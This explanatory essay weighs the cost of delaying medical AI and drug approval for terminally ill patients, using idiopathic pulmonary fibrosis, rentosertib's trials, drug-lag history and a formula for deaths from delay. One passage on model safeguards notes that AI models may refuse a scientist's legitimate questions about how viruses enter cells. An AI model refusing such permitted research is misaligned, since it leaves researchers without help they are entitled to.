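# Faster medical AI or more caution: what is at stake for people with fatal illness

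## What is being weighed against what?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already reads medical scans and helps chemists design drugs. Some of the people who build it expect much more, including treatments for diseases that nobody can treat today. If they are right, anything that slows AI or the treatments it helps to produce could lead to the deaths of people who are already ill. But some precautions keep useless or harmful drugs away from patients, and others make it harder to make biological weapons or are meant to keep advanced AI under human control. The dispute is about how much protection to give up for speed. It matters most to people with a terminal illness, meaning a disease that doctors expect to cause death within a fairly short time and that no known treatment stops.

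Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) fits that description for most people who have it. Scar tissue builds up in the lungs, for reasons doctors do not know, and breathing gets steadily harder. Median survival is about three to five years from diagnosis, according to *Real-World Health Care Resource Utilization and Economic Burden*, a study of insured US patients. *Safety and Efficacy of Nerandomilast in Patients With Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that IPF makes up nearly a third of a group of lung diseases that affects about 650,000 Americans and kills 25,000 to 30,000 of them a year.

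Suppose a 68-year-old retired teacher gets this diagnosis in December 2026. Her doctor can prescribe nintedanib or pirfenidone, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2014, or nerandomilast, which it approved in October 2025. These drugs slow the loss of lung function but do not stop it. The only cure is a lung transplant.

For another drug, rentosertib, scientists at Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify a protein that helps drive scarring and to design a molecule that blocks it. They went from target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in roughly 18 months, as they report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In a later trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in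 patients on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a larger trial, which is to follow 320 patients in China for a year each.

The teacher would like the drug now, but she has to wait unless she can join a trial or use one of the early-access routes that some countries allow. In the US, a drug that has just entered its last round of trials is approved about three and a half years later on average, which here means the spring of 2030. That date is rough, because the FDA may well want evidence from outside China. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* cites a pooled estimate from 59 studies that three-year survival in IPF is 61.8%, so more than a third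 of the people diagnosed when she was would be dead by spring 2030.

Rentosertib may not work. The trial had 71 patients in four groups, fewer than twenty per group, and lasted twelve weeks, which is a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

### From laboratory to patient

Drug development takes so long because most candidates fail. In *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) compiled average figures for each stage from published research, trial databases and FDA records.

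| Stage | What happens | Average length | Average patients per trial | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it and test it in animals | 31.2 months | none | 68% |
| Phase 1 | People take the drug for the first time, mainly to check safety | 27.8 months | 51 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | Researchers look for first signs of benefit in patients | 34.0 months | 235 | 35.9% |
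| Phase 3 | Researchers try to confirm the benefit in larger groups | 38.0 months | 630 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | Officials examine the evidence, and the company answers their questions | 16.2 months | none | 88.3% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 8.5%, the chance that a candidate in the laboratory reaches the market. For a drug that has reached phase 1, the chance is about one in eight. Drugs fail most often in phase 2, and drugs for the lungs and airways do worst there, with only 27.4% going on to phase 3.

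These odds have not improved much in decades. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of published figures and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering human trials failed. They attribute 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work, did harm, or was not handled by the body as hoped. Several of them belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, and they use the number to criticise animal tests. However, the overall failure rate agrees well with Sertkaya and Berger's.

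The stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total. Phase 2 starts on average 16.6 months after phase 1 starts, well before phase 1 ends. Allowing for overlaps at every stage, the average time is about seven years from the first human dose to approval, and a little under ten from the start of laboratory work. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a more recent and higher figure, a median of ten years for the human stages alone in 2025. IQVIA, which sells data and trial services to drug companies, blames slow recruitment, longer trials and idle time between trials. That idle time grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). So a good part of the wait is time spent finding patients and organising the next study, which makes nobody safer.

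Even after a drug is approved, patients can't get it until the company can manufacture it reliably in quantity and somebody pays for it. France reimburses nintedanib and pirfenidone only for IPF patients whose lung function is above set limits, and a significant proportion of patients there go untreated, according to *Use of supplemental oxygen therapy in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. In the United States, insurance records from 2014 to 2019 suggest that many people with IPF were taking neither drug, years after both went on sale.

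### Two ways to get a drug wrong

A regulator deciding on incomplete evidence can make two mistakes. A false approval lets a drug that does not work onto the market, and patients then pay for it, put up with its side effects and perhaps pass over something better. A false rejection turns down a drug that works, so patients go without it. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors.

With a given amount of evidence, a regulator can reduce false approvals only by increasing false rejections, and vice versa. If the FDA approved rentosertib tomorrow based on those 71 patients, it would run no risk of false rejection and a large risk of false approval. Better evidence reduces both risks, but collecting it takes time, and people die during that time. This third loss is easy to overlook because it occurs even when the drug works and the regulator eventually approves it.

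Even a large trial can leave the matter unsettled. In October 2026 the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb announced phase 3 results for admilparant, another experimental IPF drug, in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity. The higher dose also slowed it, but the result missed statistical significance, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The higher dose may be less effective, or chance may have made it look that way, and the company had not yet released the numbers that would help outsiders judge.

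Some harms come to light only after approval, when many more people take a drug. Trials of nerandomilast found no rise in sudden flare-ups of lung disease. *Interstitial lung disease exacerbations following initiation of nerandomilast* has since described five patients who had one after starting the drug. People with these diseases also have flare-ups without the drug, so five cases with no comparison group cannot show that it caused them, but the cases are a reason to keep monitoring patients who take it.

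### What "medical AI" refers to

People use the phrase for very different things, and the case for hurrying depends on which of them is at issue.

Hospitals already use many AI tools in everyday care. Newton (2026) notes in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that contain AI. Many are specialised AI, built for a single narrow task such as spotting a stroke on a brain scan. If such a tool works, patients benefit this year, and a delay deprives them of that benefit.

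Drug companies use AI to find and test new medicines, as Insilico Medicine did. According to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, small companies most often use AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already know. They less often use it to help find the target, and only a handful of programmes do both, as rentosertib's did. Nearly all of this work happens before the first human dose, so even if AI cut the laboratory stage to nothing, almost three quarters of the ten-year path would remain. AI could also help by choosing candidates that fail less often, which might save more time than faster chemistry, but a company can prove that only by putting its drugs through trials. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* acknowledged in 2025 that no drug discovered with AI had yet successfully completed clinical testing.

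Other systems, which do not exist yet, would run whole research programmes largely on their own. They would most likely grow out of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has long written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in November 2026 he told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and a number of doctors called that timeline impossible. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, rejects it too, because he believes science understands only about 5% of what goes on in the human body, according to *Pharma Giant's CEO Cools the Enthusiasm* (Kahan, 2026), a report in Hebrew for the news site ynet. The largest claims about lives lost to delay depend on a forecast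 like this, which nobody can check against results.

### What "caution" refers to

The word covers at least three policies, with different purposes and different people in charge.

*Evidence rules* say what a company must show before doctors may use a drug or device. They protect patients from treatments that fail or do harm. The main regulators that impose them are the FDA in the United States and the European Medicines Agency in the European Union, under laws that legislators have tightened over time. Since 1962, US law has required proof that a drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. Evidence rules delay treatment most directly, because trials take years, and they are what keeps the teacher from getting rentosertib.

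*Model safeguards* limit the help that an AI model will give with dangerous biology. They protect everyone, ill or not, from people who want to make a biological weapon but lack the skill. AI companies do most of this themselves, by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, or keeping some abilities for vetted users. The risk for medicine is that a scientist studying how a virus enters lung cells may ask much the same questions as someone trying to make a weapon, and get the same refusal. Research on scarring is fairly different from research on dangerous germs, so an IPF patient probably has less to lose from these safeguards than someone waiting for a new antiviral drug.

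*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. It differs from putting safeguards on a model because it also delays the release of stronger ones. Its supporters mainly fear that people could lose control of very capable systems. Companies could pace themselves or agree on limits with their rivals, and governments could compel them. In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Pacing would not affect rentosertib, a molecule that already exists, but it could delay the next drug if a more capable AI would have found it sooner. It could also delay tools like the stroke detector, but only if the rules were so broad that they covered specialised AI too. Newton, whose company assembles patients' medical records, fears this and wants an explicit exemption for medicine.

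These policies are separate, so a person can want more of one and less of another. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. For medicines, however, Amodei wants a quicker regulatory path. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates fail, and Amodei expects AI to make that assumption outdated. The failure rates above show that regulators have had good reason for it so far. Amodei's company also sells the technology that would benefit from a quicker path.

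Those who want to go faster say that disease is killing people now, and that the dangers used to justify slowing AI are largely speculative. Those who want more caution say that weak evidence harms the patients it is meant to help, and that a catastrophe with advanced AI could kill far more people than earlier cures would save. Others, including Amodei, would strictly limit frontier AI but speed up the approval of medicines.

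## Does delay cost lives, and how can the cost be counted?

People who want longer drug trials or slower AI usually give safety as their reason. The argument from the cost of delay is an answer to them. Written out, it looks like this:

1. People die of diseases that AI could help to cure.
2. Precautions make the cure arrive later.
3. A death from avoidable delay matters as much as a death from haste.
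4. Therefore anyone who wants a delay has to show that it is worth the deaths.

A delay that leads to deaths can still be justified if it prevents more harm than it causes, and some people who want AI to slow down accept that delay leads to deaths. But those deaths mean that delay can't be treated as the safe choice by default. How much they should weigh in a decision depends on how many there are, and economists and doctors have argued since the 1970s about how to count them.

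### From drug lag to AI

The argument began with medicines. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few of them were American because the FDA had withheld approval, but Congress still responded with the 1962 law that requires proof that a drug works. Drug applications grew much longer. *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (Seidman, 1977) reports that Parke-Davis sent the FDA 73 pages about a new cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 pages about the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Critics began to complain of a "drug lag".

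Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared the benefits of the 1962 law with its costs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before the law, demand for a new drug should have dropped within a few years, as doctors found out. It hardly dropped, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. The number of new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Peltzman put the law's benefit to consumers at roughly $100 million a year and its cost at $350 million to $450 million.

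The FDA answered that the fall in new drugs had started before 1962, and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985), though otherwise hostile to the FDA, adds two more doubts: new drugs became rarer in other countries too, and sales are a poor measure of health benefits, since worthless patent medicines have often sold well. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but declined to base his case on a list, because part of the estimated loss came from drugs that nobody had developed. Similarly, nobody can name the cures that a slowdown in AI would postpone.

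William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, listed and compared the drugs on sale in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. *Deadly Overcaution*, a polemic from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, reports that 98 drugs were available in just one of the two countries, 77 of them only in Britain. Wardell concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their regulator's caution. The FDA took his findings more seriously than Peltzman's. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been blocking them. By 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. So at least some of the lag came from how the FDA ran its reviews, and the agency could reduce it without giving up its demand for evidence.

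Gieringer assumed that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year causes 1,000 deaths. From death statistics and conversations with medical experts, Gieringer estimated how far drugs had cut American death rates between 1950 and 1977. At that rate, approval delays of 8 to 19 months would cause between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. By comparison, strict approval spared Americans about 5,000 deaths and serious injuries a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Gieringer concedes that most of the fall in deaths came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. The figures for delay therefore show how many lives would be lost if new drugs went on saving lives at the same rate, not how many people actually died waiting.

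The people who die in such estimates can't be individually identified, and critics of the FDA have called them an "invisible graveyard". The economist Alex Tabarrok used the phrase in the Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) to describe people who die when the FDA fails to approve a good drug.

In 2023 the argument moved to AI. When some researchers and executives called for a moratorium on AI development, a critic on Twitter objected that people with a terminal illness could not wait. The journalist Kelsey Piper took up this objection in her essay "The Costs of Caution". She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that AI that could do scientists' work might add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of medical researchers. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built models of the trade-off around a similar figure, 170,000 deaths a day.) Piper had grandparents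 in their nineties and thought fast progress in AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted AI to slow down because she thought the risk of an irreversible catastrophe was too high.

Opponents of a slowdown now use the argument without that last step. Newton complains that a pause would make patients endure harms that doctors can count today to prevent harms that may never happen. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei, who supports pacing, citing AI's "great benefits" among his reasons for rejecting an outright pause. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The harm from delay matters more in a slowdown that long.

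### A formula for the deaths

Gieringer's rule needs one more term for AI, because a year's delay in AI need not mean a year's delay for patients:

*deaths from delay = yearly deaths from the disease × share the new treatment would prevent × years of AI delay × share of that delay that reaches patients*

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that AI leads to treatments that prevent 10% of those deaths, that a pause delays AI by one year, and that half of that delay reaches patients, who get the treatments six months late. The pause then results in 10 million × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 500,000 more deaths. Only the first number comes from records. The others are round figures chosen for illustration, and changing any one of them gives a very different answer.

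| Factor changed | Lower value | Deaths | Higher value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 9 million | 450,000 | 11 million | 550,000 |
| Share prevented | 1% | 50,000 | 30% | 1.5 million |
| Years of AI delay | 6 months | 250,000 | 3 years | 1.5 million |
| Share of delay that reaches patients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 million |

A trial can measure the share of deaths that an existing drug prevents. Streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots, cut hospital deaths after a heart attack by 18%. About 700,000 Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack and 9% of them died there, so the drug could save about 11,000 lives a year. The FDA took two years to review it for this use, so the Competitive Enterprise Institute attributes 22,000 deaths to the delay. Treatments that AI has yet to find can't be tested in a trial, so the 10% for AI is a guess. That figure also counts only prevented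 deaths, so a drug that gives every patient three more months would score close to zero, although patients might value it a great deal.

Even with drugs, people disagree about when a delay begins, and the number of deaths attributed to it depends on that date. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a heart drug of the type called beta blockers, to prevent second heart attacks. The FDA estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer gets 4,000 to 5,800 deaths from the delay if it began when the main trial was published, seven months before approval, and 45,000 to 70,000 if it began with the first clinical evidence in 1974. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, says the agency promised up to 17,000 lives saved a year, and estimates as many as 100,000 deaths. The largest of these counts is 25 times the smallest, for one type of drug in one country. American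 doctors could also already prescribe another beta blocker, propranolol, for this purpose, though Gieringer says doctors are usually reluctant to use a drug in ways the FDA has not approved.

The share of the delay that reaches patients is the least known of all. The drug-lag counts use a share of 1, meaning that the full delay reaches patients. The Competitive Enterprise Institute defends this for misoprostol, a drug that prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers, which the FDA reviewed for nine and a half months. Few patients take a drug in its first weeks on sale, but the institute reasons soundly that if the review delays the whole growth in use by nine and a half months, the total loss over the years equals nine and a half months of use at its final level. Its assumption about that final level is weaker. To reach its count of 8,000 to 15,000 deaths, the institute assumes that everyone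 at risk would take the drug, which it admits might never happen.

The link is weaker for AI. If an AI model finds a drug in 2028 instead of 2027, and every later step also slips by a year, the share is 1. The share would be smaller if chemists found the drug sooner without the model, or if the drug would have had to wait for trial sites and volunteers anyway. Researchers could also make up some of the lost time if the AI they got a year late was better. A pause on frontier AI alone might leave the share close to zero for a drug that comes from specialised AI.

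Doctors can also be slow to use treatments they already have. Drugs for high blood pressure came into use in the 1950s, yet a survey in 1960–62 found that only 11.9% of Americans with the condition had it under control. The figure rose to 45% or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving those drugs a year earlier might have saved few people if doctors had still ignored them. Gieringer accepts that counts like his may be too high for this reason, although he blames part of the slow uptake on FDA limits on what companies could tell doctors. Covid vaccines were close to the opposite case, because a great many people were waiting for them. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic analysis, finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

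The estimate of 500,000 could be ten times too high or too low, and the true figure could be near zero. The calculation is still useful because anyone who says a pause would kill millions must be assuming something about each factor, and the formula lets readers ask what those assumptions are.

### Who would still be alive when the cure came?

The formula covers everyone who will have the disease. For someone who is already ill, the harm from delay depends on how long patients live.

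If 1,000 people have a disease with a median survival of one year and a constant risk of death, 500 will be alive after one year, 250 after two, and 125 after three. A complete cure that arrives after three years would save those 125. A further year's delay would halve the number saved to about 62, but 875 of the 1,000 would have died even without the delay.

| Cure arrives after | Alive at that time | Alive if the cure comes a year later | Lost to the delay |
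|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 years | 125 | about 62 | about 62 |
| 5 years | 31 | 16 | about 16 |
| 10 years | about 1 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

The bottom row applies to most of what people hope AI will bring, because a drug still in the laboratory takes about ten years to reach the market. Hardly anyone with this disease today would be alive to take it, with or without a pause.

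Delay still causes deaths, but mostly among people who are not yet patients. Suppose that new patients replace those who die, keeping the total at 1,000. With a median survival of one year, about 693 die each year. A cure that arrives after four years instead of three therefore comes too late for about 693 more people, of whom about 62 are ill now. The other 91% have not been diagnosed yet, and most of them probably feel well.

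Current patients with slower diseases are more likely to live until a cure arrives. If people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis had a constant risk of death that matched their three-year survival of 61.8%, then of 1,000 patients, 618 would be alive after three years, 526 after four and about 200 after ten. If a cure came after four years instead of three, 92 more patients would die before it arrived. That is more people than in the faster disease, but a much smaller share of those still living. The risk is not constant, since some patients have a milder form and live far longer than average, so more of today's patients would be alive for a distant cure than estimated here.

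The retired teacher with pulmonary fibrosis has more to gain from getting a drug already in trials, if it works, than from faster AI progress. A slowdown in AI would mostly affect people who get her disease in the 2030s.

### Testing the premises

Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, so a regulator who approves a poisonous drug does something worse than one who fails to save patients by delaying a good drug. The usual reply is that the regulator who delays is actively preventing a rescue, like someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. This reply applies well to evidence rules, which stop a willing company from selling to a willing patient, and to a pause that a government imposes. It applies less well to an AI company that slows its own research, since nobody normally has a right to an invention that the inventor has not made. Even holding back a lifeguard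 can be right if the rescue would endanger everyone else on the beach. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore affects how strong a reason someone needs to justify a delay, and it matters more for some kinds of caution than for others.

Newton argues against a pause by contrasting certain present harm with a feared catastrophe that is only a thought experiment, which should not outrank a randomised trial. As evidence of present harm, Newton cites a Johns Hopkins University estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this the baseline that a slowdown would protect. But 795,000 is only the first factor in the formula. Although the deaths are certain, faster AI might not prevent them. To calculate the harm from a slowdown, Newton would need to say how many of those errors AI would prevent and how much later a slowdown would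 make that happen.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, makes this objection most forcefully. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), Javorsky argues that the promise of a cure from superintelligent AI does not withstand scrutiny, and that companies use it to justify a dangerous race. If that is right, people who want a slowdown are not letting cancer patients die, because the cure was never coming. A defender of speed can answer that even a chance of a cure is worth something. If the treatments in the cancer example had only a one-in-five chance of appearing, the pause would still lead to 100,000 expected deaths. That is a fair answer, but anyone who weights uncertain benefits by their probability has to weight uncertain catastrophes in the same way.

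Another worry is that people care more about victims they can see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of a boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes him ill, television reporters film him in hospital and interview his parents, but if he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. This bias is hard to defend morally, because a death matters just as much when it gets no publicity. The bias can also favour speed. Someone who argues against an AI pause by pointing to a dying patient is using a visible victim too, and the survival figures suggest that this patient would probably die before the cure came even without a pause.

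The same habit of mind affects officials' decisions. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could find no case in which Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed the first genetically engineered human insulin, was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

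These stories come from people with a grievance against the system, but the incentive is plausible. The stories are also decades old. In the 1980s, patients with AIDS organised and made the harm caused by delay very visible, and the FDA opened new routes to experimental drugs. *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, reports that scholars are now concerned about the opposite problem, that the agency approves many drugs on insufficient studies. AI companies have a different incentive because they earn money from releasing a model early, so there is less reason to expect them to be too cautious.

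If deaths from delay and deaths from haste matter equally, they should be counted the same way. The death toll of a harmful drug is the number of people who take it each year, multiplied by the extra risk of death and by the years until somebody notices. To use invented numbers again, 200,000 users a year with an extra risk of 0.5% for three years makes 3,000 deaths. Real cases have been of that size. In the 1960s a concentrated asthma inhaler killed an estimated 3,500 children in Britain and other countries, and the first public warnings came three years after the first reports linking it to deaths. Gieringer doubts that longer testing would have caught the problem, because the children died from overusing the inhaler, which did not happen in clinics. Some harms are also too rare for any ordinary trial to detect. The antibiotic chloramphenicol killed about one patient in 25,000 to 50,000,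 and companies normally enrol only about a tenth that many people in trials.

That helps the case for speed, since caution before approval cannot prevent deaths that no trial would reveal. But Gieringer's list of drug disasters includes only accidents with at least a hundred reported casualties. It leaves out patients who took a drug that did nothing, missed a better one, and died of their disease. Their deaths look like any other deaths from that disease, so deaths caused by hasty approval go unnoticed too.

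Counts of deaths from delay have a related fault: they cover only drugs that turned out to work. About one in eight drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and a rule that let streptokinase through earlier would also have let through some of those that never reached it. Experts can't always tell in advance which drugs will work. In 1985 US government researchers stopped a trial of another clot-dissolving drug, TPA, because it seemed so much better than streptokinase that they thought it unethical to withhold it. The FDA's advisers still wanted proof that patients lived longer, and *Deadly Overcaution* treats the resulting delay as a scandal. A later study, cited in one of the paper's endnotes, cast doubt on whether TPA was any better than streptokinase.

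## How much has AI sped up the search for treatments?

A slowdown in AI can delay a treatment only if AI would have brought it sooner. By December 2026, AI had shortened the work scientists do before testing a drug in people, in some projects by a year or more. There was much less evidence that it shortened human trials or made drugs more likely to pass them. Some AI company leaders expect far more within a decade.

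### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the best test so far, because AI helped both choose its target and design the drug. Insilico Medicine's scientists used software to search measurements of genes and other molecules in tissue from IPF patients for proteins that might drive scarring. The software picked out TNIK, an enzyme that no earlier IPF drug had targeted.

Another program then proposed molecules that might block the enzyme. The program combined two methods, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review of such projects. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network generates molecules while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the generated molecules become more realistic. Reinforcement learning then steers the program towards molecules with the properties chemists want. The scientists also had the structure of part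 of the enzyme. This let the program propose molecules that would bond to one spot and fill a deep pocket in the enzyme, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains.

Rentosertib went from target to preclinical candidate in 18 months, one to three and a half years faster than the industry average, depending on whose estimate is used. Insilico Medicine puts that average at two and a half to four years, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five, and other reviewers say four to five. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months, and a reported cost of about $150,000, are Insilico's own figures. Insilico says it now needs only 13 months on average, which suggests that rentosertib was not an exception.

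Slower human testing offset much of the time saved on rentosertib in the laboratory. The drug entered phase 1 in 2021, and the first phase 3 patient got a dose in September 2026, about five years later. An ordinary drug takes about three and a half years to go from phase 1 to phase 3, according to averages that Sertkaya and Berger compiled.

The lung results that made the drug famous come from a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported it in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups. Eighteen took 30 milligrams once a day, 18 took 30 milligrams twice a day, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day, and 17 took a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment.

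The trial's main purpose was to check safety. At least one adverse event was recorded in 72% of patients on the lowest dose, 83% in each of the other two drug groups and 71% on placebo. An adverse event is any medical problem that appears during treatment, whatever its cause. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment early. Patients also stayed on their usual medicines, and one of these, nintedanib, can cause both problems by itself, so it is hard to say how often rentosertib was responsible.

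Lung capacity was a secondary measure. Patients on the highest single dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, more than the 80 or so that doctors regard as enough for a patient to notice. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. The placebo group lost an average of 20.3 millilitres, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6.

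The 98.4 millilitres is the change within the treated group, though some reviewers have mistakenly described it as a statistically significant improvement over placebo. The difference from placebo was about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range for that difference of slightly below zero to about 240, so chance could still explain it. The result also comes from the best of three dose groups, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect.

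The larger and longer phase 3 trial in China should settle whether the drug works. Insilico has also planned a 60-patient phase 2a trial in the United States, which would give the FDA some evidence from American patients. The AI work on the drug is finished, but the retired teacher with IPF still has to wait while patients enrol and researchers track whether their lungs get better or worse.

### How AI-found drugs do in trials

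One drug can't show whether AI finds better drugs in general. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 molecules discovered with AI that entered human trials between 2015 and 2023. In 2023, 67 of them were still in trials, mostly in phases 1 and 2. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded. The success rate in phase 2 was about 40%, based on even fewer drugs.

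Reviewers usually compare the 88% with historical rates of 40% to 65%, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) quotes an FDA figure of about 70% for all drugs. With only 24 drugs in the sample, the true rate for AI-found drugs could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%, so luck might explain the gap between 88% and 70%. Critics also point out that most AI projects have worked on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

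The phase 2 success rate for AI-designed drugs is about the same as for ordinary drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, for example whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI is good at designing molecules that behave well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI has not yet been shown to predict this better than people can.

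Even so, improving phase 1 alone would be worthwhile. If 88% of drugs passed phase 1 and the later odds stayed the same, a drug entering trials would have about an 18% chance of reaching the market, up from 12.5%. Companies would get almost 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates, although more than four in five candidates would still fail.

Several AI-found drugs have failed already:

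- Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo used AI to discover DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They dropped it after phase 1 although it seemed safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.
- Recursion reported that REC-994, its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, had limited efficacy.
- Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did little. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists this case and Recursion's among the field's main setbacks.
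- The British company BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug, a treatment for eczema, did not work.

The Exscientia cancer drug is the clearest example of a problem AI has not solved, which is choosing a sound idea about the disease to base a drug on. Another company had tried the same idea, and the idea was weak, so a better molecule would probably not have helped.

BenevolentAI had more success with a drug that already existed. In early 2020, when there was no proven treatment for Covid-19, the company's researchers searched a knowledge graph, a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases. They were looking for approved medicines that might both stop the virus from entering cells and calm the inflammation. They picked baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, and published the suggestion in *The Lancet* in February. The FDA authorised it for emergency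 use nine months later, in November. In RECOVERY, a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who took baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those on usual care.

Reusing an approved drug saved far more time than a quicker design stage could have. Doctors already knew the dose and the main side effects, factories already made the pills, and hospitals were full of Covid patients who could join a trial. The large supply of patients was unusual, but the other advantages hold for any approved drug. For someone who is dying now, a new use for an old drug is probably the best hope that AI offers, because it can arrive in time.

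As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on a rival pill, according to Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People disagree about whether zasocitinib should count as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Psoriasis is also rarely fatal. Approval would show that a drug made partly with AI can get through the whole process, but we would learn little from it about cancer or IPF.

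### Which steps get shorter

AI has saved the most time in choosing targets and designing molecules. It also helps chemists discard bad candidates early. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that AI is good at predicting whether a new compound will be toxic because researchers have large libraries of older compounds with known effects on people. Companies still have to test the remaining candidates in animals, which takes months.

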